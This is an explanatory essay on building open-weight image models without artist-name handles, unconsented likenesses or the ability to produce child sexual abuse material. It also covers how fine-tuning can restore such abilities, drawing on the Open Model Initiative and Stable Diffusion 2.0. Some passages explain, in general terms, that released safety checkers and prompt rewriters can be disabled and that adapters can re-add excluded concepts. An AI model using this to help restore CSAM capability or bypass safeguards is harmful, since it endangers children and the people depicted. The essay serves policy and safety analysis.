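# Building open image models without artist names, unconsented likenesses or child sexual abuse material, and what fine-tuning restores

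## How an image model learns what it can draw, and how others change it

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns to draw by training on a very large collection of captioned images, and what it can draw depends mostly on what that collection contains. Some developers publish their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, often several billion numbers, and run or alter the model on their own machine. Many open-weight models are base models, which are general models that a developer trains from scratch and expects other people to adapt, for example to a house style or a recurring character.

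A few developers have tried to publish base models that lack certain abilities, chiefly imitating a named artist, depicting a real person who has not agreed to it, and producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexually explicit depictions of anyone under 18). An ability left out on purpose is called an exclusion. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can add the excluded abilities. How useful an exclusion is therefore depends on how a model learns to draw something, and on how much work it takes someone else to teach it something new.

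### Learning by removing noise

Most current image models are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a training loop that fits in a few lines:

1. Take an image from the training collection.
2. Pick a noise level at random, from 1 (hardly any noise) to 1,000 (hardly any picture).
3. Mix the image with random noise: noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise. The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the level rises. At a = 0.25, for instance, the mixture is 0.5 parts image to about 0.87 parts noise.
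4. Have a neural network predict the noise from the noisy image and the level.
5. Square the difference between the predicted and the actual noise, and adjust the network's weights a little so that this error shrinks.
6. Repeat with another image.

To draw a picture, the program reverses this process, starting from pure noise. It subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats these steps until a picture remains. Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts roughly the direction from noise to picture, but the loop is much the same.

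The 2020 model generated images without prompts. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the caption. When noise hides almost all of a picture, the words "a red bus in the rain" make the prediction much easier, so training pushes the weights towards using any word that carries information about the pixels, without anyone having to mark which words matter.

### One new part and two ready-made ones

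Predicting noise for every pixel takes a lot of computing time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, avoided most of that computation by compressing the images first. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks each picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into a picture. Noise is added to the grid instead of the pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the openly released model family that grew out of this work, the grid has an eighth of the picture's height and width and four numbers per cell, according to *LGTM* (2026), a paper on controlling light in generated images. This reduces a 512 by 512 colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

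The model has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, the denoising network makes the predictions, and the autoencoder converts between the grid and the picture. The text encoder's numbers enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging image draws on the words most relevant to it.

Developers rarely train all three. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach as training only the denoising network from scratch and keeping a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder frozen, or unchanged. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder together with the rest, but Stable Diffusion used a frozen one from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Developers still reuse existing components. In *Lens*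 (2026), the Microsoft Lens Team built a 3.8-billion-parameter model with the autoencoder from FLUX.2, another image model, and used GPT-OSS, a language model, as the text encoder. The team trained only the denoising network on its 800 million images. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) likewise describes a network of about 4 billion parameters that was trained from random starting values and used an existing, frozen autoencoder.

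A developer can carefully filter its own images and still inherit a text encoder whose makers did not filter theirs. If the encoder is CLIP's, its training has already linked many artists' names to the look of their work, and many celebrities' names to their appearance. The encoder cannot draw, so it cannot reproduce a style or a likeness by itself, but it may well make it easier to teach the image model to do so later.

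Borrowing ready-made parts is convenient but perhaps not necessary. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained every part from scratch on 100 million captioned images. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored better than a comparison system with a ready-made language model, using 1/275 of the total training compute. It 
produces an image piece by piece, as a chatbot produces words, rather than by diffusion, and they tested it on small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Still, the result suggests that a developer could control every word and picture used to train a model.

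### Turning up the prompt

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the developer blanks out a random share of the captions, a tenth in the case of Chandrasegaran and colleagues, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At each step of drawing, the program makes both predictions and combines them:

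guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and w says how many times to count it. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1 the program overshoots: if one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then w = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. The pictures match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more, a trade that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also describes. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is one lower than this one.)

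Guidance only amplifies what the model learned in training. A larger w brings out a painter's brushwork if the painter's name already shifts the prediction towards it, even slightly. If the name shifts the prediction in an arbitrary direction, a larger w only pushes it further that way.

### How a name becomes a handle

If the captions of several hundred training images include the same painter's name, the name helps to predict the palette and the handling of paint, so the model's weights come to connect the name with them. Typing the name then produces the style. The same goes for a face that often appears beside a person's name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion users found that prompts asking for art "in the style of" a given artist did imitate individual artists. It also found that the contribution of the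 cross-attention layers depended on whether the word "car" was in the prompt, while other layers helped to form a car's features either way. A model's response to a name is therefore partly separate from its ability to draw what the name refers to, and a developer could remove the response while leaving much of the ability.

A person's face is harder to reproduce than a style when the prompt has no name or other label for it. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the most detailed description of a particular object may produce images that look different from it, and this presumably holds for faces too. A style seems easier to approximate by description, since a user can ask for thick paint and swirling skies without naming an artist.

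There is no general figure for how many examples a handle needs, but Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) measured it for a toy model that draws coloured shapes, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. The model learned to change colour after about ten examples of the relevant kind. Changing shape required more examples, and below that number almost nothing happened. They conclude that a filter need not be perfect, because a model may never learn a concept if the examples left in the data fall below that concept's threshold. A concept here is anything an image can be judged to show or not to show, such as a style, a person or an age group. This is encouraging for anyone who cleans datasets, but the experiment used only 5,000 pictures of circles and triangles.

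### Drawing what was never in the training set

Models also draw things that no training image shows, by combining concepts they learned from separate images. This is called composition. Okawa and colleagues studied it in a toy model, using eight kinds of figure that vary in shape, colour and size. They trained the model on only four kinds. It learned to draw those first, and at around the 20th pass through the data it learned kinds that differ from them in one property. At around the 40th pass it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training example in at least two properties.

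They explain that an ability can seem to appear suddenly, even though the skills it combines have been improving all along, because the chances of getting each part right multiply. A model draws a small blue triangle correctly only if it gets the size, colour and shape all right. If it gets each property right 50% of the time, it gets all three right one time in eight. At 90% for each, it gets all three right nearly three times in four.

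Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on four shapes in eight colours, withheld some of the 32 pairings, and tested the models on those. When the training set included three quarters of the pairings, the models drew every withheld one correctly. More images of the same pairings brought no consistent gain, but showing each shape in more colours helped. In a related test, accuracy rose from about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours to 100% when it had appeared in six or more. The models were worse at combining shape with number. Asked for a certain number of a certain shape, they mostly got the shape wrong, even when the training set included a high proportion of the pairings. They also failed soon after leaving the range of the training data. A model that had seen circles with a radius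 of 5 to 20 pixels was reliable up to about 24 and failed from 27.

So these models combine concepts they have learned fairly well but are bad at producing concepts missing from their training data. If that carries over to large models, removing one of the concepts in a forbidden combination is more effective than removing only the pictures that show them together. For CSAM, Creţu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult sexual content may combine the two even if its training data contains no abusive images. Filtering therefore has to remove one of the two concepts, and the model loses that concept's legitimate uses as well.

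It is difficult to check whether large models compose in the same way, since outsiders seldom have the training data. Bradley, in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), was able to search one model's training captions for the test prompt, a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", one of them describing heraldic crests in an old book, and neither described the scene. The same check was not possible for SDXL, a widely used member of the Stable Diffusion family.

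### Adding an ability afterwards

Fine-tuning repeats the training loop on a much smaller set of images, starting from trained weights instead of random ones. Its narrowest form, personalisation, teaches a model one subject from a few pictures.

DreamBooth, the method of Ruiz and colleagues, needs three to five pictures of a subject, such as a particular dog. The user captions each picture with a rare, nearly meaningless string, written here as [V], followed by an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog". Fine-tuning ties the string to this dog. The noun connects it to the model's existing ability to draw dogs, so the fine-tuned model can show this dog asleep or at the Acropolis although none of the pictures did. To keep the model from drawing every dog as this one, the method also trains it on pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model generated. For Stable Diffusion, training took about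 five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

DreamBooth in effect gives a model a new name for a chosen subject. Textual Inversion, a method developed at about the same time, instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches only for a new "word", a set of numbers that makes the model draw the subject. In Ruiz and colleagues' comparison, raters preferred DreamBooth's likeness to the subject 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%. But if a developer has removed only a subject's name and the model can still draw the subject, a new word may be enough to undo the exclusion.

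Most people who fine-tune image models share adapters, small files of added weights, rather than whole models. They usually make these adapters with LoRA, a method that *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for language models. A network's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes one of these matrices, W, and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. A rank-4 adapter has a B of 768 by 4 and an A of 4 by 768, which hold 4 × (768 + 768) = 6,144 numbers, or about 1% as many as W. For GPT-3, a language model, using rank 4 on a selection of the matrices cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

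An adapter does nothing without its base model. A user can load one, swap it for another, or add it permanently into W, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before. One party can train the base model, another can make the adapter, and a third can combine them, possibly without ever having met.

The limits of fine-tuning affect how long an exclusion might hold. Ruiz and colleagues found that using the wrong noun, or none, lengthened training and worsened the result, which suggests that the method depends heavily on what the base model can already draw. Okawa and colleagues built a training set in which small figures were always triangles in one colour, so that the model confused the properties, and then tried to repair it by fine-tuning. This mostly failed, because the model either kept drawing the wrong shape or lost older abilities as it learned the new examples. The failure may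 not carry over to large models, which have many more related concepts to build on than a tiny model with eight kinds of figure. Relearning probably takes less training the more closely the missing thing resembles what remains.

### Where a developer can block an ability

Developers can intervene first in the training images, by removing those that show a concept before training starts. This is called concept filtering, and some of it is routine. The Lens team, for example, used a classifier to remove sexual and other unsafe images from its collection, along with further filters for blur and watermarks. Developers can also keep the pictures but remove names from the captions, so that the model doesn't learn to connect those names to the pictures. This has become easier because developers increasingly replace the text found beside images on the web with machine-written descriptions. In Lens,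 GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions, which averaged 109 words. Whether a description names the painter depends on how the developer instructs the captioning model.

A developer can also choose or alter the text encoder so that a name no longer produces distinctive numbers, or change the finished weights to suppress a concept, which is called concept erasure. All of these methods alter the model itself, and someone who wants the ability back has to do some training, or at least search for a new word that restores it.

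Filters can also run outside the model. A company that hosts an image model on its own computers can reject prompts, rewrite them, or check each picture before the user sees it, and the user cannot bypass these checks. Once the weights are published, users can run the model without them. The picture checker is a separate program that runs after the autoencoder has finished the picture, so the model draws just as well without it. The first Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, and Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily disable it because the code and weights were both public. A prompt rewriter is just as easy to remove. The one in Lens is a separate language model that processes the prompt before the image model receives it, and Lens's makers advertise that others can replace it without retraining anything.

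Creţu and colleagues propose a different test of success for each case. For a model behind a service, a defence should make the number of attempts needed to produce an unwanted picture very large. For open weights, it should make adapting the model about as laborious as training one from scratch. Training Lens took 192,000 hours of A100 time, while DreamBooth took five minutes on the same type of processor to teach a model one dog, less than a two-millionth of the time. The two figures concern different models, and one dog is far less to teach than a whole missing category of images, but an exclusion would have to close most of that gap to meet the test.

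## The Open Model Initiative's three exclusions

In June 2024, the companies Invoke, Comfy Org and Civitai started the Open Model Initiative to train an open-weight base model with all three exclusions. The initiative seems never to have released such a model, but its founders wrote down what they wanted to leave out and who should be responsible if someone restored it.

### A dispute about licences

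Invoke sold image-generation software to professional studios, Comfy Org developed the ComfyUI program for running image models, and Civitai ran a site for sharing models and adapters. When they announced the Open Model Initiative, they complained that recent image and video models had restrictive, non-commercial licences, and warned that a few large corporations could end up controlling the technology.

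They had Stable Diffusion 3 in mind. Its developer, Stability AI, had introduced a monthly fee and limits on use (SiliconANGLE, 2024). *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024), from the newsletter Diffusion Digest, reports that Civitai's lawyers also objected to the licence, which they read as covering any model trained on Stable Diffusion 3's images, even one that shared none of its weights. Users would have to stop using the model and everything derived from it if Stability AI notified them of an alleged infringement, and Stability AI could change the terms every 30 days. Civitai banned the model from its site.

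The Linux Foundation (2024), which later hosted the project, described the founders' aim as irrevocable licences with no deletion clauses or recurring fees. The choice of licence matters for the exclusions because a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, may not forbid particular uses. A developer who chooses one cannot use it to forbid users from imitating a painter or faking a picture of an actor. The law still applies to those users, but the developer's main way to limit such uses is to decide what the model can do when it is released.

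A fourth founding member, LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI models, left within a day. In answers to users' questions, the Open Model Initiative wrote that it had discussed "voiced community concern" with LAION and had agreed to remove it from formal participation at LAION's request. It did not say what the concern was. Six months earlier, researchers had found CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION's best-known dataset, which would have been awkward for a project that promised to exclude CSAM. But many users that week were worried that an "ethical" model would be a censored one, and they may have associated LAION with censorship.

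A sentence about copyright changed at about the same time. In the original announcement, the founders promised to address "major, substantiated complaints" about unconsented references to artists and other individuals, while recognising training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In the version that Civitai (2024) published, they promised only to recognise fair use, a much weaker commitment. The founders objected to the references, but they did not promise in either version to stop training on artists' pictures without permission.

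### Three exclusions of different kinds

In the same answers, the initiative listed what the base model should not be able to do:

- recognise the names of artists who have not consented, in such a way that a name in a prompt singles out their body of work
- generate the likeness of people who have not consented
- produce AI-generated CSAM

The initiative acknowledged that some users would be unhappy with this, but argued that these abilities "don't belong in a base foundation model designed to serve everyone".

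As worded, the exclusion for artists bars the model from linking an artist's name to a style. The model may still train on a painter's pictures and even imitate her style, so a developer can keep the pictures and remove the names from the captions. Comfy Org was inclined to build on a better-designed version of Stable Diffusion 3, which uses pretrained text encoders, including two CLIP models. Cleaning the captions would stop the denoising network from learning to respond to artists' names, but it wouldn't remove what CLIP had already learned about them, which anyone fine-tuning the model later could use.

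It is also unclear which artists' names the initiative would remove. Responding to "substantiated complaints" suggests an opt-out, where an artist's name stays in until the artist objects, but excluding "unconsented" names suggests an opt-in, which would remove nearly everyone, including long-dead painters. The initiative did not explain how an artist would give consent, or whether the requirement applied to dead artists such as Van Gogh.

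For unconsented likenesses, the initiative ruled out the image itself, whether or not the prompt contains a name. This is stricter than removing names from captions. Without the names, a celebrity would be harder to generate, but if the training data includes thousands of photographs of her, the model may still have learned her face, and a user could search for a new "word" that retrieves it. A developer would probably have to remove or thin out the photographs as well. The developer can't remove all faces, because a model that draws people has to draw faces, and any particular person's face is one possible result.

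The likeness exclusion would mainly have protected people who are already famous and changed nothing for most others. A base model normally cannot draw a private person by name, because its training data contains few or no captioned pictures of them. The threat to private people comes from someone personalising a model with their photographs, and removing every celebrity from the training data does not prevent that.

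CSAM differs from the other two exclusions because a model can produce it by combining two concepts that are each lawful to depict. Invoke (2024) acknowledged this three weeks after the launch, when it joined a child-safety pledge organised by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Civitai had already made the same pledge. Removing a word from the captions hardly helps, because children and adult sexual content are both far too common as subjects to depend on one name, so one of the two has to be kept out of the model altogether.

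Invoke said that it already separated adult sexual content from depictions of children in any dataset it used. This separation helps only if the two sets never train the same model, because a model trained on both learns both concepts.

### Keeping nudity and leaving out children

The initiative planned to exclude any depiction of children from its datasets "as a general rule" but chose to keep adult nudity. It said that safety, by its definition, did not mean restricting sexual or nude images of adults. In 2022, Stability AI had instead filtered nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

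The initiative said it made this choice because it wanted a model that could generate a broad range of content. It also risked losing users. Diffusion Digest described users who feared heavily censored models and wanted capability to come first, and some who thought that requiring consent for training data would make open models unviable. Leaving out children must have looked like the smaller sacrifice to people who mostly make images of adults. But it is still a large one, because the model could not illustrate most picture books, or draw a school, a family dinner or a Nativity scene.

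Children are also harder to filter out than nudity. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) collected accounts from companies that had joined the Thorn pledge. One of them, Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported that its detector for sexual content was around 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age were generally less accurate. If one in twenty pictures in a collection of 100 million showed a child, and a filter missed 5% of those, 250,000 pictures of children would remain in the training data. That number is unlikely to fall below the kind of learning threshold that Okawa and colleagues found in their toy model. Creţu and colleagues have since tested this kind of filtering in a controlled experiment.

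The larger weakness is that the removed concept, children, has many innocent uses. An illustrator who needs children in her pictures would have good reason to fine-tune the model on ordinary drawings of them. Her version would then contain both concepts, children and nudity, even though she had used no abusive images and had not wanted to undo a safeguard. If the initiative had removed nudity instead, people who wanted images of nude adults would have had the same kind of reason to restore it.

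The initiative said it would "explore tooling" to help people refer to an artist's style without using the artist's name, but it gave no details. The simplest version would be captions that describe brushwork, colour and line well enough for users to ask for them directly. A tool could also group similar pictures and label each group. But if a group contained only one illustrator's work, its label would single out that work just as her name would, and the model would fail the initiative's own test. The labels would have to cover groups broad enough to contain many artists, so they would be a poor replacement for users who want one particular artist.

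### Who answers for what fine-tuning adds

The initiative did not expect its exclusions to bind anyone who adapted the model. The model would be "designed and optimized for fine-tuning", and individuals could make "personal values decisions" about what they trained into it. They would be responsible for those additions, while the developer would remain responsible for the base model.

There is a good case for this with artists and likenesses, because consent is specific. An actor may agree to appear in one studio's film and nowhere else, and the developer of a base model used by thousands of strangers, unlike the studio, has no way of knowing that. An illustrator may want an adapter of her own style for her own work without giving everyone else the same ability. If the base model lacks these abilities, people who have permission can add them. Anyone who adds them without permission has to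 gather pictures and train on them, so they can hardly claim to have found the ability by accident. The alternative, holding developers responsible for every later alteration, might also leave image models to companies large enough to keep them behind a paid service, which the founders were trying to avoid.

The argument doesn't apply to CSAM, because there is no consent to obtain and nothing for individuals to decide according to personal values. The founders surely agreed, since Civitai had already pledged to fight this material and Invoke soon followed, but the sentence about responsibility treated all three exclusions alike.

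It also leaves open whether a developer shares responsibility for an alteration that it can foresee and has made easier. Other things being equal, a model that is easy to fine-tune is also easy to fine-tune for excluded purposes. The initiative proposed no way to make it easier to teach the model a house style while keeping the excluded abilities hard to relearn. The founders had reason to expect attempts to restore those abilities. By autumn 2024 Civitai had told Thorn that since joining the pledge it had stopped more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised to produce CSAM, and that it was removing an estimated five to ten such models a month.

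Assigning responsibility to users works best if someone can see what they do. Invoke could do this for its hosted service, where it detected 73 prompts that broke its child-safety rules and reported them to the American clearing house for such cases, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For the open-source version of its software, it had no usage data at all, and told Portnoff that people used it in ways the company could not fully control. (These figures are the companies' own, and Thorn did not audit them.)

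There was also a gap in responsibility for the base model. Invoke and Civitai both reported that the pledge's duties to clean training data and stress-test models did not apply to them because they built no models, which was true at the time. But they were two of the three founders of a project that intended to build one, and the project was not among the eleven companies that Portnoff listed as having joined. Invoke had promised to test any new foundation model it trained for its capacity to produce CSAM, as far as the law allowed, but it is hard to tell whether that promise would have covered a model trained by a volunteer project. The white paper *Mapping Risks, Actors, and Interventions in an Open Source Environment* describes this as a general problem with open models, since people disagree about which risks matter most and who in the supply chain should reduce them.

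### What became of the model

The initiative joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, on 12 August 2024. It planned to assemble a transparent dataset, build an early test model, have people try to make it produce unwanted output, and release an alpha version with fine-tuning scripts by the end of the year. Later in 2024 the project moved to LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for AI, which repeated the aim to address complaints about unconsented references to artists and individuals. Neither organisation's announcement mentioned CSAM or the plan to leave out children.

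The volunteers mostly built tools for preparing data. The Open Model Initiative's *Data Pipeline* offers tools for captioning and curating large image collections. Its code repository, *OMI Data Pipeline*, has no published releases. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, the initiative lists six datasets, including a test set of about 120,000 entries from September 2024 and collections of photography and digital art last updated in August 2025. It lists one model, SVQVAE, last updated in July 2025. Judging by its name, the model is probably an autoencoder, which cannot generate images from a prompt by itself.

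On 28 October 2025, Adobe announced that Invoke's team had joined Adobe Firefly Foundry, a service that builds private image models for businesses from their own material (Adobe, 2025). Unlike a model released under an irrevocable open licence, each Foundry model is meant only for the client it was built for. The service offers another way to address consent, because each client supplies pictures it already owns.

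The initiative continued under new leadership. Zhipeng Huang, who chairs its technical steering committee, wrote in a post on its second phase that the group includes developers from the Chinese technology company Tencent and researchers from New York University and LMU Munich. Its main project is a speed-run, a shared effort to find faster ways of training image models. The committee also plans to publish complete training recipes and a common set of benchmarks. Huang mentioned ethical data curation as a focus of the first phase, but did not mention artists' names, likenesses or CSAM. Faster training may make exclusions less useful, since anyone who can cheaply train a model from scratch has less need to restore what was left out of someone else's.

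None of the founders seems to have explained publicly why the planned model did not appear. A lack of people may have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. More than 100 volunteers came forward in the first days, but the Linux Foundation's *Generative Art Engines* counts 46 contributors to the project, against 11,046 for ComfyUI. Users in June 2024 guessed that training would cost between $50,000 and $300,000 or more, and the 192,000 processor hours used for Lens would cost $288,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour. The founders also reported verbal offers of computing time.

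As of December 2026, the initiative's public pages show no text-to-image model, with or without the exclusions. Nobody has therefore been able to fine-tune the model it described and see how much work it takes to restore the missing abilities.

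## Stable Diffusion 2.0: nudity filtered out, artists' names lost

In December 2021, two and a half years before the Open Model Initiative began, OpenAI released a small version of its text-to-image model GLIDE, with pictures of people removed from the training data. This version had 300 million parameters. OpenAI kept the full model, which had 3.5 billion, private because its researchers feared it would make convincing fakes much easier to produce. In 2022 OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data for its next model, DALL·E 2. That November, Stability AI did the same for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model with far more users than GLIDE. Users soon found that the model also no longer imitated many artists' styles when given their names.

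### GLIDE without people

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) found pictures of people by labelling several thousand images by hand, training a classifier on them, and setting it to miss fewer than 1% of those that showed anyone. An early version missed people who were in dim light or partly hidden, and a better image-recognition model fixed the known cases. In a fresh sample of 1,024 pictures, they checked every one the classifier had let pass and found no people. A sample of that size can't rule out that about three in a thousand pictures with people still got through, which would be several hundred thousand in a collection of several hundred million.

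If any did leak, GLIDE learned little from them. The researchers tried adversarial prompts and never got a recognisable person. They also paired GLIDE with a public CLIP model, which had been trained on unfiltered pictures and could steer each step of image generation towards the prompt. Together the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions. The same CLIP model did about as well when it steered another public image model, so GLIDE's release added little to what people could already do. But the result was an early sign that an unfiltered component can bring back some of what a developer has filtered out.

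The small model was also worse at things nobody had meant to remove. It drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, and it had more trouble with odd combinations such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues blamed the smaller dataset for the poor symbols. The two datasets came largely from different collections, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the filters caused. The researchers' safety tests did not include fine-tuning the model on pictures of people, so they don't show how much training would restore the ability to draw them.

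### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service. This time it kept people in the training data and filtered out graphic violence and sexual images. In a post about the filters, OpenAI said it had set them to remove too much rather than too little, because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule.

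To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, but it drew "a ceo" almost exclusively as a man, a stronger bias towards men than the unfiltered model showed. OpenAI also counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

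To correct for this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting the training error on each dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come in two tidy groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to set the weight:

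weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered one, so each dog picture gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat picture gets 0.75. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories rather than learn to copy the filter.

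The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that with the weights applied, the drop in the frequency of "woman" shrank from 14% to about 1%, and "man" became about 1% more frequent than in the unfiltered data. Reweighting takes little compute and seems to work well, but it needs some pictures to survive the filter, so it couldn't have restored GLIDE's ability to depict people.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives two reasons: to recover training data and to reduce the bias against generating women. OpenAI could do this because it also checked prompts and finished pictures on its own computers. Stability AI could not run such checks once users had downloaded its model.

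### A cut-off of 0.1

The first Stable Diffusion models, released between August and October 2022, were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images in which researchers later found child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For version 2.0, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company started from a subset of images selected for their visual appeal and removed adult content with LAION's NSFW ("not safe for work") filter. The filter is a classifier that gives each image a score called punsafe, roughly the estimated probability that the image is explicit.

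Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives Stability AI's cut-off score as 0.1, so the filter discarded any picture that the classifier rated at least 10% likely to be pornographic. If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least four in five of the discarded pictures scoring between 0.1 and 0.2 would not be pornographic. The card also notes that the company trained the model from scratch, so its denoising network had no knowledge of nudity from an earlier version.

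Many of these pictures showed people. Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the dataset, and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. The company said that pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. The announcement does not list the kinds of innocent pictures the filter removed, but they probably included swimmers, dancers and classical nudes.

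Version 2.1 followed about two weeks after 2.0, with what Stability AI called less restrictive filtering. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the card for the higher-resolution model, lists 55,000 further training steps at the old cut-off of 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 steps at 0.98 for the lower-resolution model. At 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly explicit, so a picture with a score of 0.9 stays in. Stability AI maintained that the filter still stripped out adult content, which could be largely true if the classifier scored most pornography above 0.98.

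Stability AI made version 2.1 by fine-tuning 2.0, so the developer was the first to restore some of what its own filter had removed. At the 2,048 pictures per step given for version 2, the model processed about 317 million pictures in those 155,000 steps, counting repeats. But Stability AI was repairing people, anatomy and art styles all at once, so the figure is a poor guide to how much training it would take to restore a single subject.

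Neither announcement mentions a correction like OpenAI's reweighting. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, generated 50 pictures per prompt with versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and classified the people in them by apparent gender. "Emotional person" produced 87% women in version 1.5 and 82% men in 2.1. Pilots went from 84% to 100% men. A filter that removes more women than men would have this effect, but CEOs went from 98% to 91% men, and the text encoder also changed between the two versions, so the filter is a plausible but unproven cause of the shift towards men.

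### Children or nudity

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the filter on the chat service Discord. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. By this reasoning, known as the argument from composition, one of the two had to be removed. Mostaque chose to remove the NSFW content, though the Open Model Initiative later planned to keep nudity and exclude children instead.

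Many users called the filtering censorship. Unstable Diffusion, a community that made sexual images with the model, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that artists can draw anything with a brush and that new tools should be no different. But a brush doesn't help someone who can't draw, and Mostaque was worried about what the model could produce by itself. He replied that no critic had been able to explain why anyone should publish a model containing both children and sexual content.

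Other complaints were about quality. Creative Bloq quotes a user who thought no improvement in the model's design could make up for the loss of so many good pictures. The users had a point, at least about pictures of people, and Stability AI said it had adjusted the filter after listening to them.

Mostaque's rule against having both children and nudity in an open model could cover only the model that Stability AI published. He told critics that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, comparing the base model to a pizza base on which users put their own toppings. Anyone who did so would again have a model that could generate both. The company had also already released Stable Diffusion 1, which could generate both and which users could keep on their own machines.

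### Why Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working

Greg Rutkowski paints dragons, battles and castles, often for games. In 2022 he became perhaps the most imitated artist in the world. His name appeared around 93,000 times on Lexica, a search site that indexed more than 10 million Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, while Picasso and Leonardo each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer. Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models, according to Harrison Dupré in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

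Users who typed his name into version 2.0 no longer got his style, and many concluded that Stability AI had granted the request. Mostaque denied this. He attributed the change to a new text encoder and said the company had not blocked artists' names or removed their work.

Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures it never disclosed, while version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote, adding that anyone who wanted them would have to fine-tune them back in. The switch to OpenCLIP also made many celebrities harder to generate. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits, a subject Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss.

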